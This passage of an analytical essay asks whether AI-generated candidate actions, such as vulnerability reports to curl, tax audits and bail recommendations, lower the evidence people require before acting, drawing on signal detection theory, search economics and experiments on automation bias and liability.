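# When machine-generated candidate actions lower the bar for human action

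## What would it mean for machine proposals to lower the bar for action?

AI systems increasingly propose specific actions for people to take, such as striking a building, auditing a tax return, or merging a change into a program. Each proposal is a *candidate action*, and a person, the reviewer, usually decides whether to carry it out. Software now produces candidates far faster than people can check them. People may therefore act more often because they have more candidates to choose from. They may also approve candidates on evidence they would once have found too thin. The worry is that machine proposals lower the *acceptance threshold*, or bar, which is the least evidence or expected value at which a reviewer approves a candidate.

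The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, are receiving more and more reports of suspected security flaws. In September 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2025), put the number at three or four a week. The project had collected almost 600 in more than six years, and only a small fraction had proved valid. A year later, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) described a week with about ten new reports a day, a rate that would exceed 3,600 a year. On November 5, a single automated email brought 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service through which the AI company Anthropic searches open-source software for security flaws. The curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced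 the flaw it described (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

Those figures give no evidence of a lowered bar. The curl team had decided to apply a stricter standard to flaws of the lowest severity, so in this case the flood of reports came with a higher bar. Another team might have responded by lowering its bar, and a count of reports and fixes would not show it.

### Three routes to more action

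Suppose a team acted on ten candidates a month before it had a machine's help and now acts on sixty. The increase may be due only to a longer list. A reviewer who applies the same standard to many more candidates will approve more of them, both good and bad.

Acting may also have become cheaper. Several of the OSS-Scanner reports arrived with a proposed patch. A few of those patches were almost exactly what curl needed, though more often a person still had to work through the report and write the fix. When the machine does part of the work, a reviewer can sensibly act on a weaker case than before: the evidence she asks for drops, while the expected value she asks for stays where it was. (The saving may be hers alone. An audit letter that software drafts in a second costs the taxpayer who receives it as much as ever.)

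Or the reviewer may ask for less evidence even though acting is no easier and a mistake would do just as much harm. This is the only case in which the bar has dropped in the sense that worries people.

Longer lists, easier action and weaker standards can all lead to *added actions*, which are actions that people would not have taken without the machine's proposals. The remedy depends on the cause, because retraining a reviewer whose standard hasn't changed will not fix a bad list, and improving the list will not restore a standard that has weakened.

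### Scoring cases and generating them

Some tools score cases that would reach a reviewer anyway. A radiologist reads a mammogram whether or not software has marked it, and a child-protection worker must decide about each call to the hotline. The software changes how each case looks to the reviewer, but not how many cases there are. Other tools generate candidates that nobody would otherwise have considered. Stenberg notes that the bugs AI finds tend to be ones that no user ever ran into, whereas a user's complaint is already some evidence that a problem matters.

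This difference makes the effect of a tool that generates candidates harder to measure. To study a scoring tool, a researcher can show the same case to one reviewer with the score and to another without it, and compare their decisions. This does not work for a generated candidate, because without the tool the second reviewer would have no case to decide. The researcher has to compare everything an organisation does with the tool to everything it does without it, and even then the number of added actions is uncertain. Stenberg, for example, thinks that if curl had not signed up for the scans, someone else would probably have found and reported the same flaws.

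Many tools fall between the two. Software that scores every tax return works on documents that arrive anyway, but no inspector would have opened most of them, so a high score in effect creates a candidate for audit. A workable test is whether a person would have had to decide about the case without the software.

### Signal detection: separating skill from standards

Psychologists devised signal detection theory to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. It also applies to a reviewer deciding which candidate actions on a list to approve. Good candidates, those on which acting would be right, tend to make a stronger impression on the reviewer than bad ones, but some bad candidates make a stronger impression than some good ones. The reviewer sets a threshold for the strength of impression and approves every candidate above it.

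Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of good candidates that the reviewer approves. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad candidates that she approves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, uses the same pair of rates: warranted action counts as a hit, and unwarranted action as a false alarm. From these come two measures:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

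c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, or bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. *Sensitivity*, d', measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad, as the distance between the centres of the two groups in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means the reviewer is cautious, and a lower c means the reviewer needs less evidence. The formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

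Both measures are necessary because a single rate is ambiguous. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch for rare events and catch fewer of them over time. These people may have become less sensitive or more cautious, and false alarms can be used to distinguish the two because they rise when sensitivity fades and fall when caution grows. Similarly, a reviewer who approves more of the good candidates with a machine's help may have become more discerning, in which case her false alarms should fall, or she may have lowered her bar, in which case they should rise.

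Readers who compare studies need to check what each one counts as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats a corrected error as the hit, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise frame oversight as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Under that convention, d' stays the same but c changes sign.

### A worked example

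A reviewer receives 100 candidates, of which 40 are good. She approves 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Of the 38 resulting actions, 32 (84%) are right and 6 are wrong.

Now a machine supplies 1,000 candidates, of which only 100 are good. The reviewer applies the same standard as before and approves 80 of the good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones. Of the resulting 170 actions, 47% are right.

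Finally, suppose the same reviewer applies a more relaxed standard to the same 1,000 candidates, approving 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. She takes 270 actions, of which 90 (33%) are right and 180 are wrong.

| | 100 candidates, 40% good | 1,000 candidates, 10% good | Same 1,000, relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Actions | 38 | 170 | 270 |
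| Share of actions that are right | 84% | 47% | 33% |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 17% | 27% |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

Sensitivity is 2.12 throughout. The criterion stays at 0.22 when the list grows and drops to −0.22 when the reviewer relaxes her standard, so only the second change lowers the bar. Wrong actions had already risen from 6 to 90 when the list grew, while she was still applying her original standard. Relaxing that standard added 100 actions, of which 10 were right, no better than if she had drawn names from the list at random.

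In this example, her bar is the strength of evidence she requires, so it can stay the same while the weakest case she approves becomes less likely to be good. Under the model, a candidate exactly at her bar has about a 52% chance of being good in the short list and about a 15% chance in the long one, because good candidates are much rarer in the long list. To keep that probability steady, she would have to require stronger evidence as the list got worse. The next section considers whether a careful decision-maker should do that.

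The argument also assumes that the base rate, the share of candidates that are good, falls as lists get longer, which is not always true. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, cites figures from a talk on Microsoft's queue of vulnerability reports. Submissions rose tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and then fell to 24%. Even at the lower share, about 2,400 reports a month had nothing to fix, and each takes an engineer at least an hour.

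### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself

The acceptance rate, the share of proposals people approve, is often cited by critics of machine-made lists, but it depends on both the quality of the list and the reviewer's standard. The reviewer in the example, with H at 0.80 and F at 0.10, would approve 73% of a list that was 90% good and 17% of a list that was 10% good. In the table, her acceptance rate falls from 38% at the start to 27% after she relaxes her standard, because the list deteriorated in the meantime.

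Some machine-made lists are good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search of open-source software in which an AI model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. People, mostly at outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% proved valid. A reviewer would have been right to approve about nine in ten of them. The figure also depends on what counts as approval. In the curl case, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability.

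The success rate of the approved actions looks like a better guide, but it fails for a similar reason. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show this with police searches, and they set the bar as a probability of finding contraband. Suppose that some drivers in one group have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest a 1% chance, while in another group the chances are 50% and 1%. Officers who search anyone above 10% will succeed in 75% of their searches of one group and 50% of their searches of the other, with an identical bar for both. (Research on policing calls this success rate the "hit rate". It is not H.)

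Even together, the search rate and the rate at which searches find contraband do not show which group faces the lower bar. In another of their illustrations, officers search "red" drivers more often than "blue" ones (71% against 64%) and find contraband less often when they do (39% against 44%). Officers would produce those numbers if they searched red drivers when the chance of contraband was at least 30% and blue drivers when it was at least 35%. Thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue would also produce them, provided the risk among blue drivers is more spread out.

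Settling the matter requires measuring H and F separately, on cases whose right answer is known. Even then, small samples cause problems. If a reviewer approves none of 20 bad test cases, F is zero and z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of approvals and one to the number of cases, so F becomes 0.5/21, or about 0.024.

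The measure c can also fall while the reviewer's line stays put, because it locates the line relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A lower c is therefore good evidence of a lower bar only when d' holds steady. Ellis observes that obvious junk is easy to dismiss, while plausible reports that turn out to be nothing take more work. Suppose a machine's bad candidates look convincing enough to raise F from 0.10 to 0.20 while H remains at 0.80. Then c falls from 0.22 to 0 even though the reviewer's line hasn't moved. In this case d' also falls, from 2.12 to 1.68.

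### Automation bias and the effect of volume

The best-known explanation for why people approve too much of what a machine proposes is *automation bias*. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define it as a tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that people may favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it. The idea is older than today's AI and has a long record in aviation. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of this bias.

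Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that it affects both novices and experts, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. On a list of only proposals, the machine has already recommended every item, so deferring to it can only make approval more likely.

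A shift caused by volume differs from automation bias, which depends on the source of a proposal and can appear with a list of one. A volume effect depends on the length of the list and could arise even if junior colleagues had written every item. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations lowered people's evidence thresholds in an experiment where everyone judged the same number of cases, so volume cannot have been the cause. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a mechanism that doesn't require trust in machines: when reviewers' capacity grows slowly and submitters can easily expand their output, review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds the capacity. An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing the apparent source of a fixed list, then changing the list's length while keeping the source the same. Outside the laboratory,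 they are likely to occur together. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do when someone reviews a long list.

Overload can push towards action or away from it, depending on the *default*, meaning what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the reviewer from the example can read only four-fifths of her list. If the default is approval, her H becomes 0.84 and her F 0.28, because every item in the unread fifth is approved. This gives a c of −0.21, almost as low as when she deliberately relaxed her standard, though d' drops to 1.58. If the default is rejection, the unread fifth is rejected instead, and c rises to 0.52.

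## Should a careful decision-maker accept more or less when options multiply?

When a machine lengthens the list of candidate actions, the right bar for accepting one may rise, fall or stay the same. This depends much less on the length of the list than on changes in the quality of the candidates, the resources needed to find one, the number of actions that can be taken, and the time the reviewer can spend on each case.

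### When the mix of candidates changes

The reviewer in the worked example saw her list grow from 100 candidates, 40% of them good, to 1,000, 10% of them good. If missing a good candidate is exactly as bad as acting on a bad one, she should approve any candidate that is more likely to be good than bad. The evidence she needs depends on the odds before she looks. On the short list, the odds that a candidate is good are 2 to 3, so her impression must be more than 1.5 times as likely to come from a good candidate as from a bad one. On the long list, the odds are 1 to 9, so this cut-off rises from 1.5 to 9.

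For any base rate p, the cut-off is (1 − p)/p. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the matching value of the criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

With her d' of 2.12, the best criterion is 0.19 for the short list and 1.04 for the long one. Her actual criterion of 0.22 was nearly ideal for the short list but is much too lenient for the long one. At 1.04, she would approve 51% of the good candidates and 2% of the bad, for a total of 67 actions, 51 right and 16 wrong. At 0.22, she takes 170 actions, and most are wrong. If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, she would have done better to take no action from the long list.

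An unchanged bar can therefore be a mistake. Someone who checks only whether a reviewer's standard has dropped would find nothing wrong here.

If the machine filters well, the reviewer should lower the bar. On a list that is 90% good, the cut-off is one ninth and the best criterion is −1.04, so she should approve 98% of the good candidates and 49% of the bad ones. With a stricter standard, the harm from missing more good candidates would outweigh the benefit of rejecting more bad ones. The right bar can also change within a few months. As the reports in Microsoft's queue improved, the cut-off there fell from 0.72 to 0.32. An engineer would have been right to become less demanding over that period if the two kinds of error were equally harmful.

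Acting on a bad candidate and missing a good one are seldom equally harmful. Maniscalco and colleagues account for this by multiplying the criterion by the ratio of the loss from acting on a bad candidate to the loss from missing a good one. If a missed security flaw is between five and six times as harmful as a wasted fix, the reviewer's old criterion of 0.22 is right for the long list after all. Two teams with the same list and the same skill can therefore properly set very different criteria, and an outsider can't tell which team is too lenient without knowing how harmful they think each mistake is.

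### Cheaper searching makes a searcher choosier

Economists who study search reach a different conclusion, because they start from a person who needs only one good option. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, considered someone looking for work who pays a fixed cost for each job offer, sees what the offer is worth, and either takes it or keeps looking. The best policy is to accept the first offer above a single critical value, now usually called the reservation value, z. It satisfies

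search cost = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the value of the next offer, and the right-hand side is the average amount by which that offer would exceed z, counted as zero when it falls short. When z is the reservation value, this average gain equals the cost of looking at one more offer.

If offers range evenly from 0 to 1, this gives z = 1 − √(2 × cost). At a cost of 0.08, the searcher accepts the first offer of at least 0.6. When the cost drops to 0.02, she waits for at least 0.8. She then looks at five offers on average instead of two and a half, and the one she accepts is worth 0.9 on average instead of 0.8. By this reasoning, a machine that makes candidates easier to find should raise her bar.

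Lower search costs may still lead to more action. In McCall's model, people whose search costs are too high don't search at all, which he used to explain why some workers give up looking. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.7 to someone. At a search cost of 0.08, she doesn't search, because searching is worth only 0.6 to her. At 0.02, searching is worth 0.8, so she searches and eventually acts. The lower cost makes everyone who was already searching more selective, but it also leads her to act when she otherwise wouldn't have.

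*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended the theory to options that differ from one another. Its searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and range of possible prizes, and she can keep only one prize. Every box has a reservation price, which she can calculate from that box alone. She opens the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once her best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Adding a thousand more boxes changes her bar for stopping only if the new boxes have lower fees or might hold better prizes. Her bar also drops as she works down a varied list, because she leaves the least promising boxes until last, so a reviewer who grows more lenient over an afternoon may be following the optimal rule rather than getting tired.

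One of Weitzman's examples shows how the bar for investigating an option can differ from the bar for acting on it. A company can develop one technology for 15, which will save it either 100 or 55 with equal chances, or another for 20, which has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safe technology has a much higher expected value, yet the company should develop the long shot first, because it can still develop the safe one if the long shot fails. Ignoring the time each project takes, the reservation prices are 70 for the safe technology and 140 for the long shot. A machine that produces many long shots may therefore give people good reason to check more of them, but not to act on any they haven't checked.

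Overestimating the quality of the machine's candidates has opposite effects in search theory and in signal detection. McCall shows that a job seeker who overestimates the wages on offer turns down good jobs and searches too long, whereas a reviewer who overestimates the share of good candidates approves too many. The job seeker knows what each offer is worth, so her optimism affects only what she expects to come next. The reviewer has only a noisy impression of each candidate, and her optimism affects how she interprets it. Most decisions about candidate actions are closer to the reviewer's. An analyst looking at a flagged tax return, for example, doesn't know what an audit would find.

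Search theory also assumes that taking one option means giving up the others. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points out that Weitzman's model leaves out a large class of problems in which the payoff depends on all the prizes uncovered, not only on the one kept. A tax office can audit many returns and a software team can merge many changes, so their candidates compete only when something limits how many they can act on.

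### A limit on the number of actions

Suppose a team has room for ten actions a month, and the value of its candidates ranges evenly from 0 to 1. With 20 candidates, the tenth best is worth about 0.52. With 200, it is worth about 0.95. The team's bar has risen steeply, though nobody decided to be stricter, because accepting a weak candidate would now displace a stronger one. The bar also rises, on a smaller scale, when someone has room for one action and several options arrive together. McCall notes that a searcher who receives more than one offer at a time should consider the best of the batch. In the even-range example, receiving two offers at a time instead of one, with no extra search effort, raises the reservation value from 0.6 to about 0.7.

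The reviewer in the worked example took 38 actions from her short list. If she can still take only 38, she should approve only the strongest cases on the long list:

| Standard applied to 1,000 candidates, 10% good | c | Actions | Right | Wrong | Chance that the weakest approved case is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bar | 0.22 | 170 | 80 | 90 | 15% |
| Best bar with no limit | 1.04 | 67 | 51 | 16 | 50% |
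| Best bar with at most 38 actions | 1.50 | 38 | 33 | 5 | 73% |

The limit protects her from the worst effects of a poor list, but she gains little from it. From 100 candidates she got 32 right actions and 6 wrong ones. From 1,000 she gets 33 right and 5 wrong, because she is no better at telling good candidates from bad, and the bad ones have increased much faster than the good.

Machines often also remove the limit on how many actions a person can take, because they do part of the work of acting. Without that limit, the reviewer should lower her standard of evidence from 1.50 to 1.04. The 29 actions this adds are right 62% of the time, so they are worth taking if a wrong action is as bad as a missed right one.

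### When attention runs short

A person with 1,000 candidates has less time for each than a person with 100, so her impressions are noisier (in signal-detection terms, d' is lower) and she should rely more on what she already knew about the list. Suppose d' falls from 2.12 to 1. On a list that is 10% good, the cut-off is still 9, but a noisy impression is rarely that strong, so the best reviewer approves about 8 actions out of 1,000 instead of 67. On a list that is 90% good, she should approve about 992.

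That calculation holds the quality of her attention fixed. Economists who work on *rational inattention* let the decision-maker choose how closely to look, but subtract from her payoff for each unit of information she uses. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, found that her choices then depend partly on the true payoffs and partly on her prior beliefs. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply this to a person who must approve or reject something that may be good or bad. If a correct decision adds 1 to her payoff and each nat of information (about 1.44 bits) subtracts 0.5, she looks just hard enough to be right 88% of the time. On a list that is 40% good, she approves 37% of the candidates. On a list that is 10% good, she rejects everything unread, because that already makes her right 90% of the time. For the same reason,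 she approves everything unread on a list that is 90% good.

Rubber-stamping can thus be a sensible response to a good list, at least for someone who has to do the reading and faces only ordinary consequences for mistakes. Raising the price of information increases approvals when more than half of the list is good and reduces them when less than half is. If the price doubles from 0.5 to 1, the approval rate falls from 37% to 28% on the 40% list and rises from 63% to 72% on a 60% list.

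The model also shows how a helpful machine can produce new errors. Without the machine, the reviewer faces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are good, and she rejects them all. Suppose the machine removes 750 candidates that are certainly bad. The other 250 are 40% good, which makes them worth reading, and she approves 92 of them, 81 rightly and 11 wrongly. Her total errors drop from 100 to 30, but her wrongful approvals rise from none to 11. *Human and Machine* shows more generally that, in this setting, accurate but incomplete input from a machine always improves overall accuracy but can increase false positives.

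That reassurance depends on there being only two possibilities, good and bad. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that advice never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average when there are two possible states, whatever the payoffs, but that it can when there are three. In their example, treatment helps severely ill patients a great deal, helps low-risk patients a little, and harms a third group. Without AI, a doctor investigates before deciding and treats about 23% of patients. When an AI system identifies the severe cases perfectly, she treats only those, 10% of the total, and stops investigating the others because further tests no longer seem worth the effort. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6% even though she treats fewer patients, but she is better off once the saved effort is counted.

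Many candidate actions have more than two possible states. A report to curl, for example, may describe a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing at all. Chen and colleagues also show that wherever harmful advice is possible, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions first worse and then better. People can stop checking a machine's output before the machine is good enough to replace their checks.

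All these models describe someone who knows how reliable the machine is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a person short of attention might use a machine's shortlist as her prior, her starting belief about which options deserve thought. This works well while the list stays selective. If the machine starts including weaker candidates and she still treats a place on the list as an equally strong recommendation, she will approve too many options. The less time she has, the more she will rely on that prior. How many options there are of each kind may matter too. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, finds that when options take effort to tell apart, choices shift towards the most common kind.

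Someone who controls the machine can change the length of the list instead of leaving the reviewer to cope with it. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopper who describes what she wants and an AI assistant that decides how many products to show her. Both describing her wishes precisely and looking through the results take effort. The best list is shorter when looking takes more effort, and longer when describing does. They argue that the assistant should produce just one long research report, because such reports take a lot of work to evaluate.

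Dong and colleagues' assumptions favour long lists. The shopper's search effort grows with the logarithm of the number of products, so going from 500 to 1,000 adds no more effort than going from 5 to 10. She also picks out the best product without error, and needs only one. An engineer checking vulnerability reports, however, spends about as long on the thousandth as on the first. When review time grows in proportion to the length of the list, the best list is far shorter than in their model. The model's assistant also takes the shopper's effort into account, whereas a company that scans other people's software for flaws may do none of the work of reading the reports it sends.

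### When a wider range of action is efficient

Acting on a wider range of cases is efficient if every added action is worth its full cost, including the cost to people other than the reviewer. Let B be the benefit of acting on a good candidate, L the harm of acting on a bad one, and k the effort that any action takes. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the candidate is good exceeds

(L + k) / (B + L)

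Suppose that auditing a return that hides income brings in 10, auditing an honest one does 5 of harm to the taxpayer, and each audit uses staff time worth 4. The tax office should audit when the chance of hidden income is above 60%. If software cuts the staff time to 1, the break-even chance falls to 40%, and the office should audit some people it was right to leave alone before. Reducing the harm from a wrong action also lowers the break-even chance. For example, a team that can undo a bad code change in a minute has good reason to merge changes it is less sure of.

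Now suppose the office ignores the harm to honest taxpayers. Before the software arrives, it audits anyone above 40%, when the threshold should be 60%. Afterwards it audits anyone above 10%, when the threshold should be 40%. The office makes the same mistake in both cases, but expensive staff time used to limit the consequences. A machine that reduces the staff time needed to act, but not the harm to the people affected, will make such a mistake worse even if nobody's attitude to evidence changes. Maniscalco and colleagues caution that a criterion is optimal only for a particular measure, and the office's measure leaves out the harm to honest taxpayers.

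Other cases of widening are mistakes even by the decision-maker's own standard. She may keep a bar that suited a better list, or approve candidates unread when too few are good to justify it. She may also lower her bar because the machine saved her the effort of finding candidates, although acting on a bad one does as much damage as before. On the long list, if a wrong action and a missed good one are equally harmful, each action she takes should have at least an even chance of being right. The 170 actions she takes at her old bar come close to that on average, at 47%, but the 103 beyond the best 67 are right only 28% of the time.

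## Does a machine's suggestion change how much evidence people ask for?

Even one suggestion can change how much evidence a reviewer asks for. In most studies that compare decisions with and without a machine's verdict, people move towards what the machine suggests. It is harder to tell whether they are asking for less evidence or now believe they have more.

### Measuring the bar in a laboratory

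The most direct measurement comes from the experiment by Benk and Miller, who gave word puzzles to 290 people in Britain. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. Some themes were absent, but misleading words made them seem present. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group worked alone, and the other four groups had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

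| Help from the AI | Change in c, compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence but no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, so someone who looked only at performance would have missed the change, which is large enough to matter. If the reviewer in the worked example lowered her criterion by 0.34, she would take 244 actions from her long list instead of 170, and only 8 of the extra 74 would be right.

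People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while people who worked alone or saw only evidence did not. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle made participants better at spotting real themes but had no effect on their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. This goes further than their data, because all the participants were lay people.

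The lower bar was not necessarily worse here. People working alone were very cautious, with a criterion of 1.16, and those who saw recommendations with explanations were still cautious. If half the themes were real and both kinds of error were equally bad, the ideal criterion was 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to it. The AI could also recommend either answer. Someone who seldom accepts a theme will accept more of them just by sometimes agreeing with a less strict AI. The experiment therefore shows that recommendations lowered the bar in this case, but not that they always do.

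### New recommendations, same risk scores

Judges who set bail have more at stake than the puzzle-solvers, who had little to lose. In Kentucky, a change in the law made it possible to separate a machine's recommendation from its prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

Throughout that period, court officers used the same checklist to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, from 0 to 24. An officer phoned the judge, described the case, and could report the risk as low, moderate (6 to 13 points) or high (14 or more), but did not give the score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. On June 8, 2011, a new law took effect that recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate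 risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

Under this law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group. The recommendation added no information for a judge who had already heard that a defendant was "moderate" risk, so the rise suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges.

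Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. Judges were already more lenient with the lower group before the law, partly because those defendants had the milder label and fewer previous felony convictions. The gap grew from 6.5 percentage points before the law to 12.7 afterwards, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 6.2 points.

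There was a complication, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To correct for this, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The effect of the label there before the law was about 80% of its later size, so she inferred that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%. (The figure of 50% in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, predates the correction.)

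The recommendation also changed decisions about people who were obviously low-risk. Among defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The judges could hardly have learned anything new about these defendants from a "low risk" label.

Albright thinks the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. People can see a judge's error when someone she released commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved well. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

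Her results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Having to give a reason for an override is itself a small burden. Judges may also have been responding to lawmakers' views on how lenient to be, since the cut-off was a political choice. It put 90% of defendants in the group recommended for release, when judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. To match the old practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. A printed guideline might have had the same effect as a computed one. Albright cites earlier research showing that sentencing guidelines influence judges even when miscalculated.

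The Kentucky judges moved towards the recommendation, which here favoured restraint. They needed less reassurance to release someone and more evidence of risk to require money bail. Albright also describes a US immigration enforcement agency whose release rate halved after it removed recommendations to release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time. Suggestions therefore don't inherently favour action, although every suggestion does when the list contains only proposals to act.

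### How the fear of overruling a machine moves the bar

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formalize this pressure in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person who overrules a recommendation and turns out to be wrong suffers a loss on top of the ordinary loss from the mistake.

Take an inspector at the tax office from the previous section, with B = 10, L = 5 and k = 1, who should audit when the chance of hidden income exceeds 40%. Now suppose that software recommends an audit. If she skips it and the return later proves to have hidden income, she will have to explain herself, which costs her D. With p as the chance of hidden income, she audits when

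pB − (1 − p)L − k ≥ −pD

The left-hand side is what she expects from auditing, and the right-hand side is the penalty she expects if she doesn't. Rearranged, this gives

p ≥ (L + k) / (B + L + D)

If D is 5, her bar falls from 40% to 30%. If the software instead recommends leaving the return alone, and the same penalty applies to auditing an honest taxpayer against its advice, her bar rises to 55%. These changes don't depend on what she learns from the recommendation. A good recommendation to audit should also raise her estimate of p, and the penalty lowers the p she needs before she audits.

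Suppose that in the worked example a wrong action and a missed good one are equally harmful, and that the penalty D doubles what the reviewer personally loses by wrongly rejecting a candidate. Her best criterion then falls by ln 2/d', or 0.33. On the long list, she takes 98 actions instead of 67, and 18 of the 31 extra actions are wrong. Lowering her criterion is a sensible way to protect herself, but it harms the people affected by the wrong actions.

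The extra loss may come from an audit, a complaint or a lawsuit, but it may also be psychological. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion has the same effect if people treat the recommended action as their reference point. Someone who feels losses from that point twice as strongly as gains will behave as though D equals B, as in the case just described. This could help explain why the bar fell in a word-puzzle experiment where participants faced no risk of a lawsuit.

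A larger penalty makes people follow the machine more closely. The penalty has the most effect when a person is uncertain and none when she is sure of the answer. It does harm because she stops acting on information the machine lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then lead to worse decisions than no advice.

The penalties for acting wrongly and for wrongly failing to act probably differ. Doctors are rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary test on a machine's advice, but they may be sued for ignoring its warning. Where acting is the cautious choice, as it often is with possible diseases or dangerous people, fear of blame will make a machine's warning harder to reject than its reassurance.

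### Does following the machine protect people from blame?

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this with an imaginary lawsuit. A doctor consults an AI system about chemotherapy, chooses either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the patient is harmed. The researchers varied the AI's recommendation and whether the doctor accepted it. 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

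The clearest comparisons keep the dose constant. Among Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Following the AI raised the score by about 0.4 points at either dose. The effect was less consistent in the German samples, where it was significant only for the nonstandard dose among doctors and only for the standard dose among lay people.

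In all three groups, rejecting the AI's advice to give standard care looked less reasonable than accepting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting looked about equally reasonable, probably because the protection from following the AI offset the risk of unusual treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had reported the same pattern in a sample of 2,000 American adults.

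So the protection seems real but modest. The experiments recorded the opinions of people judging a doctor after the event, but the size of D depends on how much blame the doctor expects when she decides, which neither experiment measured.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who lack evidence can sometimes decline to decide. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort.

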